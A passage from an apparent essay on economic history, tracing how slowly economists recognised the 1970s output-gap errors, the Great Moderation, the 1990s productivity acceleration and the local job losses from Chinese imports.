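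| | Officials' estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Potential output after five years | 123.4 | 115.9 |
| Actual output | 118 | 118 |
| Output gap | −4.4% | +1.8% |

The economy is overheating, but officials think demand is seriously short and try to raise it. Each further year they rely on the old trend adds more than a percentage point to their error.

Orphanides measured the error by comparing the output gaps that the government published at the time with estimates from 1999. The published gaps made the economy look too slack by about two percentage points in 1969 and by more than ten in 1975. The government first estimated that output in the second quarter of 1975 was about 15% below potential, then revised this to 10% in 1977 and to about 8% in 1979. Later estimates put it at around 5%.

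Three errors contributed to the overestimate of slack. Statisticians had underestimated actual output, and their later revisions account for as much as five points of the error in 1975. The estimated trend was too high. The Council's assumed natural rate of unemployment, 4%, was too low. Under Okun's law, a rule of thumb, economists in the 1970s assumed that each point of unemployment above the natural rate meant output was about 3% below potential, so a natural rate set two points too low could add six points to the apparent slack.

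Orphanides then asked what a sensible central bank would have done with these figures. He used a rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, which described the successful American policy of the late 1980s and early 1990s well:

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

With inflation at 6% and no output gap, the rule gives an interest rate of 10%. If officials believe output is 10% below potential, it gives 5%.

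When Orphanides applied the Taylor rule to the 1970s using data as revised by 1999, the rates it gave were much higher than those the Federal Reserve had set. That gap had been the usual evidence that policy was careless. When he used only the figures available in each quarter from late 1968 to 1979, the rule's rates were surprisingly close to the actual ones. A central bank following a respected modern rule would therefore have made much the same mistake.

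The rule also shows how a lasting error becomes lasting inflation. In Taylor's version, the interest rate settles two points above inflation when the economy is steady. Setting the rate in the formula equal to inflation plus 2 gives:

inflation = 2 − perceived output gap

If officials correctly see no gap, inflation settles at 2%. If they always see a gap of −6% that isn't there, it settles at 8%.

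Records of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee suggest that the gap influenced its decisions. In August 1970, when inflation was above 4%, the members first split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because the staff forecast that output would still be 5.5% to 6% below potential the following spring, and the committee eased. In May 1975 the staff told the committee that the economy had so much slack that even considerably faster growth would hardly affect prices. The committee did not ease further that time, but inflation still exceeded the staff's forecast.

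### How much the bad data explain

Orphanides's argument depends on officials having believed the published gaps. Taylor replied that politics had distorted the estimates since the late 1960s, and that serious analysts such as Burns ignored them. A large gap helps an administration justify stimulating the economy. The Council's 1977 report gives the charge some support. In it, the Council raised the official full-employment rate of unemployment, its counterpart to the natural rate, from 4.0% to 4.9%, but suggested in the text that the true figure might be closer to 5.5%.

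Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell estimated the output gap using what a well-read official could have known at the time. By the mid-1970s several economists had put the natural rate of unemployment at about 5.5%, mainly because women and teenagers, who had higher unemployment rates, made up more of the labour force. Unemployment peaked at 8.9% in 1975, 3.4 points above that estimate. Multiplying by three gives an output gap of −10.2%, against an official −16.2%. (They measure gaps in logarithms, so the government's 15% becomes 16.2%.) Okun's original 1962 formula gives almost exactly the official figure if the natural rate is still 4%.

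In Taylor's rule, an output gap of six points changes the interest rate by three points. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell also applied the rule using gaps measured from a straight-line trend, which economists of the 1970s could easily have calculated. The resulting rates were generally higher than those the Federal Reserve set, especially after the recessions of 1970 and 1974–75. They conclude that policy was too loose even judged only by the data available at the time.

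They also find that the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were consistently too low during and after both recessions, which looks like under-reaction. The Fed appears to have cut interest rates by 0.7 to 1.0 points for each point of slack, compared with 0.5 under Taylor's rule. Bad data can't explain that stronger response, which suggests officials were particularly unwilling to tolerate unemployment.

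Elections may have added to the pressure. Gordon and colleagues call the boom of 1972–73 perhaps the leading postwar example of a political business cycle, in which a government stimulates the economy before an election and restrains it afterwards. The Federal Reserve let the money supply grow faster while price controls held inflation down. Within three months of Nixon's re-election, the government had partly dismantled the controls and money growth had begun to slow. The timing fits a political motive, but officials who believed the output gap was large might have done the same without one.

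Politics alone doesn't explain the official estimates either. Otto Eckstein, who ran a private forecasting firm, wrote in 1976 that output had fallen 14.5% below its full-employment path, close to the government's figure. Peter Clark, whose work led to the 1977 revision, later found "very little disagreement" among the estimates of potential output that researchers produced between 1964 and 1974. Some of the studies Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell rely on came out in 1976 and 1977, too late to inform the decisions of 1975.

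Officials may have partly corrected the published figures for themselves. Throughout 1976 the Federal Reserve kept interest rates about two points above the level the rule implied on official data. The rule would have implied those higher rates if the gap had been four points smaller, and the Council revised its estimate by that much the following January. Experts can therefore change their minds sooner than their official estimates suggest.

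The official estimate of the output gap for 1975 was wrong by roughly eleven points. Up to five of those points came from output figures that statisticians later revised, which is data lag. About six came from keeping the assumptions of 1962 after other economists had begun to replace them, and much of that was probably excess lag. These are rough figures from different methods, so they add up partly by luck. They also apply only to the output gap, not to inflation. Sharp rises in food and energy prices caused more than half of the increase in inflation between late 1972 and the spring of 1974, and as in 2021, it was hard to tell how much of the rest came from excess demand.

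After leaving the Federal Reserve, Burns said in 1979 that officials had been late to recognize both the rise in the natural rate and the productivity slowdown. That October Paul Volcker, by then the Fed's chairman, began tightening policy sharply. Consumer price inflation fell from more than 13% during 1979 to less than 4% during 1982, while unemployment reached 10.8%. By then economists had accepted the slowdown and the natural rate, but they still disagreed widely about the size of each. In 1983 James Tobin, who had served on President Kennedy's Council, wrote that nobody knew what the natural rate was and that estimates ran from 5% to 8%. Under Okun's law as economists had used it in the 1970s, that range implied estimates of the output gap that differed by about nine percentage points.

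## 1984 to 2005: calmer business cycles and faster productivity

After the recession of 1981–82, American economic growth averaged about what it had before but varied far less from quarter to quarter. Economists later called this the Great Moderation and dated its start to 1984, but no journal published evidence of a break until 1999. By then productivity growth had also sped up, and economists took about five years to accept that.

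### The fall in volatility

Two pairs of economists found the break independently. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, used a model in which the economy switches between recession and boom, and allowed for one permanent change at an unknown date. They found that the most probable date was the first quarter of 1984, and that the gap between growth rates in recessions and booms had narrowed.

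McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, reached the same date using a different method. They predicted each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's, using data for 1953 to 1997. Then they searched for a break as Andrews's test does, but in the typical size of the prediction errors rather than in average growth. The variance of the errors dropped from 1.20 before 1984 to 0.26 afterwards. They traced the change to the production of durable goods, such as cars and appliances, and found no similar break at that time in the other G7 economies.

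A fall this large should have been easy to detect. Lorden's formula for the shortest possible delay also works for a change in variance, with the information in each observation equal to (r − 1 − ln r)/2, where r is the new variance divided by the old. Here r is 0.21, which gives 0.38 per quarter. If an analyst tolerates one false alarm a century, or one every 400 quarters, the delay is ln(400)/0.38, or about sixteen quarters. An analyst who was watching for such a change, and knew roughly how big it would be, could have found it by 1988.

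Two economists at the Federal Reserve wrote about the decline in volatility in 1990, in an unpublished internal memo that Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, describe as the earliest analysis they know of. The rest of the profession took most of another decade to notice. The usual models assumed that the noise in growth had a constant variance, so few economists checked whether it had changed. Because of that assumption, the standard model of recessions and booms also had difficulty detecting the recession of 1990–91, which was moderate by the standards of the 1970s but severe for the calmer economy. When McConnell and Perez Quiros let the variance switch as well as the average, the model no longer identified recessions and instead found a single switch, to low variance, in the early 1980s.

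Much of the delay after 1990 was therefore probably excess lag, although good tests for a break at an unknown date weren't available until 1993. Economists also had little pressure to check for a break, since a calmer economy required no urgent action.

Whether the calm would last depended on its cause. The standard deviation of yearly growth had fallen from 2.7 percentage points in the 1970s to 1.5 in the 1990s. Stock and Watson attributed 10–25% of the reduction to better policy, another 20–30% to milder shocks to productivity and commodity prices, and the remaining 40–60% to unknown forms of good luck. If they were right, 1984 may have marked the start of a long quiet spell rather than a structural break.

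### The Solow paradox

Productivity growth had stayed low since 1973, although firms were buying computers in large numbers. In 1987 Robert Solow, who had served on the automation commission of the 1960s, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this mismatch the Solow paradox.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, trace how economists dealt with it. Some responded that there was nothing to explain. In growth accounting, the standard method for dividing growth among its sources, an input's contribution to output growth is its share of total costs multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers account for 1% of total costs and their stock grows by 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to output growth. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that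 computers had contributed 0.21 percentage points of the 2.27% annual growth in output between 1980 and 1992.

Paul Krugman and Robert Gordon were more pessimistic. In 1993 Krugman considered whether the gains were merely late, decided they probably weren't, and worried that productivity growth might fall further. Gordon, who had changed his mind about the Phillips curve within a year, argued in 1998 that "there is something wrong with computers". He thought they were of limited use in services, that extra speed and memory brought diminishing benefits, and that much of what people did on them was unproductive.

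### What forecasters could see

The acceleration had already begun when Gordon wrote this. Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of long-run productivity growth made at the start of each year by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a regular poll of mostly private economists. The last two columns show growth in the year just ended, as first published and as published in 2004. All figures are percentages.

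| Start of | CBO | CEA | SPF (mean) | Previous year's growth, first figure | Same year's growth, 2004 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
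| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The early estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was the most misleading. The January 1997 figure of 0.7% was based on three quarters of data, and the first full-year estimate, a month later, was 0.8%. Over the following year, a new survey of working hours lowered estimated growth in hours by 0.6 points, and statisticians also raised their estimate of output. These changes brought productivity growth for 1996 to 1.9%, and by 2007 the official figure was 2.7%. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), the first estimates showed productivity growth slowing from 3.4% in the year ending in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% in the following year, while the revised data show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%.

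Forecasters were hardly too pessimistic, given the data published at the time. As of February 1997, published productivity growth had averaged 0.7% over the preceding ten years. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* reports that the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) stayed at 1.5% from 1992 to 1998, about twice what the 1997 data supported.

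Until October 1999 the national accounts treated a firm's spending on software as a running cost, like electricity, so it did not count towards GDP. Then statisticians reclassified it as investment, which does count. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) suggests that this revision, with other changes made at the same time, brought the data closer to showing the acceleration in productivity that optimists had suspected.

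By January 1999, before software was reclassified, the figure for 1996 had already reached 2.5%, so that change can explain only a small part of the rise to 2.7%. The 1999 changes in method also added more to growth in the slow years (0.4 points a year for 1987–94) than in the fast ones (0.2 points a year for 1995–98). The blog's own comparison covers 1989 to 1995, for which average productivity growth was revised from 0.89% in the September 1996 data to 1.40% in the February 2000 data. Raising growth for those earlier years did not make the acceleration look bigger.

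To separate bad data from slow learning, Edge and colleagues reran their updating rule with data as revised by 2004 instead of the data available at the time. The rule's estimate for 1997 rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. The estimate for 2000 was 1.9% with either set of data, still below the average growth of about 2.4% since 1996. Late and mistaken data therefore explain the very low estimates for 1997, but the shortfall in 2000 came from slow learning.

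### How Greenspan inferred the change

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, suspected that productivity growth was picking up before the official figures showed it. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces his reasoning through the transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting committee. In December 1992 he suggested that computers had done little for productivity because firms had lacked the software to use them, and that this was changing. He had heard this from manufacturers, and he cited Microsoft's share price as a sign of software's value. By December 1995 he was citing the economist Paul David, who had studied why factories gained so little from electricity at first. Their owners had to reorganize production around it, which took decades. Greenspan presented all this as a hypothesis and said it might take five to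 ten years to confirm.

His best argument came from wages, prices and profits. The labour cost of a unit of output rises with pay and falls with productivity:

growth in unit labour cost = growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour

In 1996 wage growth was picking up and inflation was stable, but profits were growing rapidly. Suppose pay rises by 3.5% a year and output per hour by 0.7%, so that unit labour cost rises by 2.8%. If firms' prices and other costs both rise by only 2%, their profit margins shrink. Margins can widen only if productivity grows by more than 1.5%. At the September meeting, Greenspan said that the behaviour of prices made sense only if productivity was rising much faster than the statistics indicated (Wolman 2026, *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*).

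The inference was weak because cheaper materials would also let firms hold down prices while their profits rose. Food and energy prices were stable, and globalization and deregulation were probably holding other costs down. *The AI Moment?* (2026), a speech by San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly, lists these among the other explanations for the economy's performance. Daly worked at the bank in the 1990s and recalls that Greenspan relied heavily on detailed evidence from firms. For example, retailers were using inventory software to reduce their stockpiles, and trucking companies satellite navigation to avoid driving empty.

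Greenspan also asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to break the official data down by sector. Their figures implied that output per hour in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people found believable. Businesses can record their sales fairly accurately, so the price indexes seemed the more likely source of error. If an index shows prices rising by 4% when they rose by 2%, a 5% increase in sales appears as 1% growth in output instead of 3%.

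Greenspan later described this study as his key evidence against those who wanted to raise interest rates. It gave good reason to think the official figures were too low, but it was weak evidence of a break. An error that had persisted for twenty years would have lowered measured growth both before and after 1995, so it could have hidden an acceleration only if the error had grown.

The committee left its interest rate at 5.25% in September 1996, although unemployment was below the staff's 5.5% to 6% estimate of the natural rate. A substantial minority of members favoured a rise. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, kept falling gradually through 1997, while unemployment fell to 4.7%.

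Alan Blinder, who had been Greenspan's deputy until early 1996, disagreed with him at the time and in 1997 put the productivity trend at 1.1%. He now says that Greenspan "saw a genuine phenomenon before it was visible in the data", according to Fortune (2026). But Greenspan had already told the committee in March 1993 that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the change was real. Even in the data as revised by 2004, productivity grew 0.5% in 1993, 1.3% in 1994 and 0.6% in 1995. Anyone checking his 1993 claim in early 1996, even with perfect data, would have called it a false alarm. Greenspan later dated the break to 1995.

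### Why the Fed's staff resisted

The staff had a reasonable case for estimating trend productivity growth at only 1%. In August 1992, David Stockton, a senior Fed economist, told the committee that productivity normally jumps at the start of a recovery, because firms get more out of their existing workers before they hire new ones. The same thing had happened in the early 1980s. People had then talked of a new trend of 2% or more, but growth over the rest of the decade fell short. Stockton said the trend might be better than 1%, but that he "wouldn't bet on it". The staff raised their estimate to 1.3% by early 1993 and to 1.5% in May 1998, after revisions to the data.

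Most of Greenspan's colleagues sided with the staff in 1996. In a symposium published by The International Economy (2026), one of them recalls that much of the committee was convinced inflation was about to accelerate. Greenspan was freer to disagree than a junior economist with the same hunch and no better evidence would have been, because he ran the institution whose forecasts he doubted.

Better evidence existed. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on several hundred large firms from 1987 to 1991 to estimate that a dollar of computer capital added about 81 cents a year to output, or roughly 50 cents after depreciation. They wrote the paper in 1993 and presented it at the Federal Reserve, among other places. Yet Anderson and Kliesen find that the committee hardly ever discussed academic work of this kind. This evidence would not have settled the argument, since very high returns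 on a small stock of computers add little to total growth, but it could have made the reports from executives harder to dismiss as anecdotes.

Policymakers who believed productivity was growing faster could still disagree about interest rates. Al Broaddus, the president of the Richmond Fed, thought the trend might well have risen and wanted higher rates for that reason. He argued that households and firms that expect larger incomes borrow against them and spend the money before the extra output exists. Higher rates would give them a reason to wait. Broaddus voted for tighter policy twice in late 1997 because he expected inflation to rise, but it didn't. By 1998, Greenspan was also worried that productivity gains were pushing up share prices and that shareholders were spending their new wealth. Starting in June 1999, the Fed raised its rate by a total of 1.75 percentage points.

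### What persuaded the sceptics

The consensus estimate of long-run growth rose suddenly between early 1999 and early 2000. The CBO raised its estimate by 0.5 points, and the CEA and the SPF raised theirs by 0.7. Another year of strong growth had come in, and statisticians had just published a large revision of the national accounts. When the SPF's organizers asked forecasters in autumn 1999 how much the revision alone had changed their view of long-run growth, the average answer was about 0.2 points. Most of the increase therefore had another cause, presumably that strong growth had lasted too long to dismiss.

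Gordon changed his mind more slowly. He estimated trend productivity growth at 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. Part of the increase in 2000 came from the new accounting methods. He still believed that the business cycle explained much of the recent growth. He thought the rest came entirely from making and buying computers, with no gain in efficiency in the wider economy.

The recession of 2001 was a good test of the argument that the productivity growth of the late 1990s was merely cyclical. Productivity usually weakens in a recession because output falls faster than firms lay people off, but it grew by 2.2% in 2001 and 4.8% in 2002. Anderson and Kliesen think this dispelled the remaining doubts about whether the acceleration would last. Economists who had held the cyclical view now had a failed prediction to explain, as believers in the old Phillips curve had in 1970.

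Economists who used growth accounting changed their conclusions without changing their method. In 1995 Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh found that computers contributed only about 0.15 percentage points a year to output growth. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) traced a large part of the recent gains in total factor productivity to the industries that made computers, semiconductors and similar equipment. In the meantime, investment in information technology had boomed and its prices had fallen faster. The newer studies also counted software and communications equipment. Jorgenson and colleagues later estimated that information technology accounted for almost 80% of the increase in productivity growth between 1973–95 and 1995–2000.

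Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) uses a regime-switching model to test whether a better model could have detected the break sooner. With all the data up to 2025, the model clearly identifies the mid-1990s as the start of a period of high growth. With data only up to the end of 1997, the estimated probability of high growth was rising, more for labour productivity than for TFP, but was still well short of certainty. Both estimates use revised data, so an economist in 1997 would have had even weaker evidence. Comparisons with the present AI boom tend to omit how uncertain the break was at the time.

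There was therefore little excess lag, if any. The break came in about 1995, but the published figures showed no clear sign of it until early 1999, and forecasters had largely accepted it by early 2000. The CEA may be an exception, since its estimate was still 1.3% in January 1999, when the CBO's was 1.8%.

### The "new economy"

Some commentators readily accepted that the economy had changed. *Business Week* announced a "new economy" in 1997 and called information technology a "transcendent technology", and the writer Kevin Kelly predicted a "tectonic upheaval" the following year. In *Has the Productivity Boom Finally Arrived?* (1999), Plosser asked whether the slowdown that began in 1973 was over, and he kept that question separate from the wider enthusiasm about a new economy. Productivity growth had indeed recovered, at least for about a decade, but several of the other claims about the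 new economy turned out to be wrong.

Some people believed that recessions were becoming a thing of the past. In November 1996 *The Wall Street Journal* reported a growing consensus that "the big, bad business cycle has been tamed". Economic fluctuations had in fact become smaller, and the journalists noticed this three years before the first academic article on it appeared. But an economy with smaller fluctuations can still have recessions, and the next one began in March 2001.

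The claims about the stock market were worse. In June 1998, according to Greenspan, securities analysts expected company earnings to grow by 13% or 14% a year over the next five years. Even if the economy had grown by a brisk 6% a year in money terms, earnings growth of 13.5% would have raised the share of profits in national income by about 40% over those five years. No plausible change in productivity could have caused that, because faster productivity growth also raises wages.

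The Nasdaq index of mainly technology shares peaked in March 2000, just after the CBO, the CEA and the private forecasters made their biggest upward revisions. By October 2002 it had lost more than three quarters of its value. Greenspan had treated rising share prices as one of the signs of better productivity, and the two moved together for a few years. But as shares fell, output per hour grew even faster than in the late 1990s.

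### The overshoot

Productivity growth had held up through both the crash and the recession, so forecasters became more confident. By 2004 the median SPF forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years had reached 2.5% a year. According to Kishor, actual growth fell to 1.3%. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017), by the Canadian research centre CSLS, finds a similar drop in the business sector, from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–2015.

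Each year from 1992 to 1998, forecasters underestimated growth over the following decade by between 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points. In 2004 they overestimated it by 1.2 points. Kishor concludes that forecasters follow the recent past closely and miss turning points. Because they learned gradually, they were late to recognize both the acceleration and its end.

Government projections were wrong too. In January 1997 the CBO expected a federal deficit of $278 billion in 2007. Four years later, after more than doubling its forecast of productivity growth to 2.7%, it expected a surplus of $573 billion for 2007. The actual result was a deficit of about $160 billion, although tax cuts, wars and the 2001 recession were a large part of the reason. The CBO had meanwhile lowered its productivity growth estimate to 2.2%, partly because it thought the surge after 2000 had raised the level of productivity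 once and would not raise its future growth.

There were good reasons for that view. Jorgenson and colleagues found that information technology accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement in productivity growth in 2000–2005 over 1973–95, compared with nearly 80% in the late 1990s. Investment was flat after 2000, so capital per hour kept rising mainly because people were working fewer hours. The economists expected this to be temporary. Yet in early 2007 they lowered their projection of productivity growth for the next decade only from 2.6% to 2.5%. They saw little evidence that the United States would return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s, although productivity had already been growing at about that rate for two years.

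A few people were more suspicious. The economist Dean Baker noticed that growth had averaged only 1.5% over two and a half years, and wrote that this was at least a very serious cyclical slowdown and might be the end of the upturn that began in 1995. Gordon had never accepted that the boom would last. He argued in 2004 that the invention of the internet was a one-time event, and that a rush to replace computers before the year 2000 had inflated investment. Jorgenson and colleagues report that in October 2006 Gordon projected growth of 1.8% a year in output per hour for the whole economy, compared with the CBO's 2.1%. He was one of the last economists to accept the acceleration and among the least surprised when it ended, but even his forecast was too high for the decade that followed.

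## 1990 to 2019: Chinese imports and American jobs

A lasting change in productivity growth eventually shows up in national statistics, but the harm Chinese competition did to American workers was much harder to see there because it fell mainly on a limited number of places. American manufacturers employed about 17 million people in both 1991 and 2000, but only 13.9 million in 2007. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and most economists took about fifteen years after that to accept that its exports had badly damaged some American communities.

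### The consensus of the 1990s

In the 1980s pay became more unequal in the United States, and many commentators blamed imports from poorer countries. Economists took the idea seriously. According to standard theory, which goes back to a 1941 paper by Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson, trade with a country where labour is plentiful can lower wages even as it raises national income.

During the 1990s Paul Krugman, Richard Freeman and others tried to work out what wages would have been without those imports. One method was to estimate how much work it would have taken to make the imported goods at home, and treat that work as an addition to the labour force. If the imports are equivalent to 4% more workers without a degree, and each extra 1% lowers their relative pay by 0.7%, then imports reduce that pay by about 3%. This is noticeable but too small to explain most of the rise in inequality.

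Krugman (2019) recalls in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization* that manufactured imports from developing countries were worth only about 2% of rich countries' GDP, so economists concluded that their effect on wages was real but modest. Some thought even that was too high. In *Globalization*, a reply to Krugman published by Equitable Growth, Brad DeLong argues that this trade did not lower the wages of less skilled Americans at all before the mid-1990s.

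The consensus fitted the data of the time. Low-income countries supplied only 9% of American manufacturing imports in 1991. Their share rose to 15% in 2000 and 28% in 2007, almost entirely because of China. Annual imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, measured in 2007 dollars.

But the consensus also depended on how economists studied trade. They measured its effects on broad national groups, such as everyone without a college education, and assumed that workers who lost their jobs would move to other industries or regions, which would spread the loss thinly. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) points out that there was already evidence against that assumption. A 1993 study had found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less, and a 2000 study had found that less-educated workers seldom left depressed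 areas.

Competition from Chinese imports was concentrated in a few industries. *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, reports that 82% of American workers were in industries with no measured exposure to it between 1991 and 2007. About 5% were in industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15 percentage points relative to the industry's output. Job losses that concentrated have little effect on the national total. If five out of a hundred equal-sized towns each lose a tenth of their jobs, national employment falls by only 0.5%.

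### Comparing places

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, looked for the effect by comparing local labour markets. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties linked by people's journeys to work. They then assigned each zone part of the growth in Chinese imports, according to what its workers made:

exposure per worker = sum over industries of [(local jobs in the industry ÷ national jobs in the industry) × growth in Chinese imports] ÷ all local workers

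Suppose a zone with 100,000 workers has 2% of the country's furniture jobs and no other industry that competes with China. If furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion, the zone's share is $200 million, or $2,000 per worker.

When Americans buy more furniture, imports and American furniture jobs may both rise, so a simple comparison of exposure with job losses would hide some of the harm from competition. The economists therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts the growth in imports but has no other connection to American jobs. Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports in each industry to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If Chinese furniture was selling rapidly in all of these countries, China had probably become better at making it. They assigned this growth to zones using employment from ten years earlier, in case local firms had already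 changed their plans in expectation of Chinese competition.

They found that each extra $1,000 of exposure per worker over a decade reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.6% of the working-age population. Without the instrument, the estimate was less than a third as large. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure rose by about $3,500 per worker in Providence, Rhode Island, and about $400 in Orlando, Florida. That difference implies that Providence's loss of manufacturing jobs, as a share of its working-age population, was 1.8 percentage points larger than Orlando's. That is a large loss, given that only 10.5% of working-age Americans had manufacturing jobs in 2000.

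Few people seem to have left the affected zones, and other local employers did not hire those who lost their jobs. For each $1,000 of exposure, the share of working-age people with any job fell by 0.77 percentage points. Unemployment accounted for 0.22 points of this fall. The other 0.55 points were people who had stopped looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. About one in ten of those who lost work went onto federal disability insurance. Disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments from the main programme for workers displaced by trade, so almost none of the damage was visible in that programme's spending.

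### From local losses to a national total

Autor and colleagues multiplied their local estimate by the national average growth in exposure. The result implied that Chinese imports explained 44% of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population from 1990 to 2007. When they counted only the import growth they could attribute to changes in China, the figure fell to 21%, or 1.53 million jobs.

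Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, added the effects on other firms. When a furniture factory closes, for example, its timber supplier loses sales too. These are their estimates for 1999 to 2011:

| What the estimate covers | Jobs lost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers competing directly with Chinese imports | 560,000 | Suppliers and customers, new jobs in other industries, lower spending by people who lost income |
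| All manufacturing, including suppliers and customers | 985,000 | New jobs in other industries, lower spending |
| The whole economy, including suppliers and customers | 1.98 million | New jobs in other industries, lower spending |
| Local labour markets | 2.4 million | Effects that cross from one area to another |

Manufacturing employment fell by 5.8 million over the same period, so direct competition accounts for about a tenth of the decline. Even the largest total would have been hard to notice in national data, because it averages 200,000 jobs a year over twelve years, and EIG puts ordinary job losses from layoffs and closures at about 30 million a year.

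### Objections to the estimates

The national totals are much less certain than the local losses. Comparing Providence with Orlando shows how much worse Providence did, but it can't show any effect common to both. *You Autor Know* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that cheap Chinese parts may have helped manufacturers everywhere. If so, imports could have raised total manufacturing employment even as the most exposed areas fell behind. The paper adds that other poor countries, such as Vietnam, might have taken many of the same jobs if China hadn't.

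Autor and colleagues acknowledged that their total assumes an absolute loss. They thought this plausible because the United States bought far more from China than it sold there, so new export jobs could not make up for the losses. To test the objection about parts, they left imported parts out of the exposure measure, which reduced the estimated effect by 18%. Subtracting exports to China reduced it by about 25%. These checks suggest that the local losses were real, but they can't rule out a benefit shared by every zone.

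In 2019, Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu counted American exports to all countries. According to AEI's *Learning the Right Lessons from the China Shock*, they found that export jobs fully offset the jobs lost to Chinese imports. This is good evidence that trade as a whole did not reduce employment. It is weaker evidence about China, since many of those exports would have grown without Chinese imports. A new job making aircraft in Seattle also does little for a laid-off worker in Providence.

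The instrument is also open to dispute. Many rich countries had housing booms in the 2000s, so their imports might have risen together for reasons unrelated to China. When Autor and colleagues dropped steel, glass and cement, which builders use heavily, the estimate barely changed. Automation might also have weakened the same industries in every rich country and so drawn in Chinese goods. They could not rule this out, but they pointed out that efficiency in Chinese manufacturing was growing by 8% a year, about twice the American rate.

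Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects. AEI reports that Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel improved the method in 2022 and found an effect 55% smaller. Two of the three estimates in a 2023 paper by Clément de Chaisemartin and Ziteng Lei were positive, though all three were imprecise.

Autor and colleagues also checked whether the exposed areas were already in decline, and found no sign of unusual losses there in the 1970s or 1980s. But such checks often adjust for local conditions in 1990, which already reflect what happened in the 1980s. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (Arora 2026) shows that this can hide an earlier trend. The link between later exposure and the most recent prior change in employment was −0.02, practically zero, with conditions measured in 1990, but 0.12 with conditions measured in 1975. The check is therefore less reassuring than it looked,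 though this does not show that the estimated job losses were too large.

*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the disagreement. Many jobs moved from manufacturing to services in well-educated areas, including much of the West Coast, but few did in much of the Midwest and South. About 40% of the manufacturing losses came from establishments that stayed open but changed their main business, for example to research or wholesaling. An earlier version (2019) reported large manufacturing losses in less-educated areas but no evidence of net job losses nationally, so severe local harm can occur even when total national employment changes little.

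Even the original researchers have not settled how much of the decline in American manufacturing employment was due to China. In 2021 Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed to China 59% of the fall in the manufacturing employment rate between 2001 and 2019. Their 2025 summary, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, attributes about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs to China. A recent study by Zhuokai Huang and colleagues, described in AEI's *The China Shock, Revisited (Again)* (2025), finds that growth in China and Japan raised living standards for the United States as a whole.

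### Places recovered, but many workers did not

By 2019 local averages had become misleading too. *Places versus people* follows individual workers from 2000 to 2019 using confidential census records. After 2010 the exposed areas gained more jobs than they had lost, mostly in lower-paying services such as shops, restaurants and schools. But the new jobs went largely to young adults and immigrants who were entering work for the first time. People in these areas who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to leave employment or take lower-paid work, and less likely to move away.

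Records of individual workers show that much of the recovery in local employment came from a new generation of workers. An economist who looked only at local employment in 2019 might have missed this and concluded that the old models were right and the adjustment had just been slow.

### Why recognition took so long

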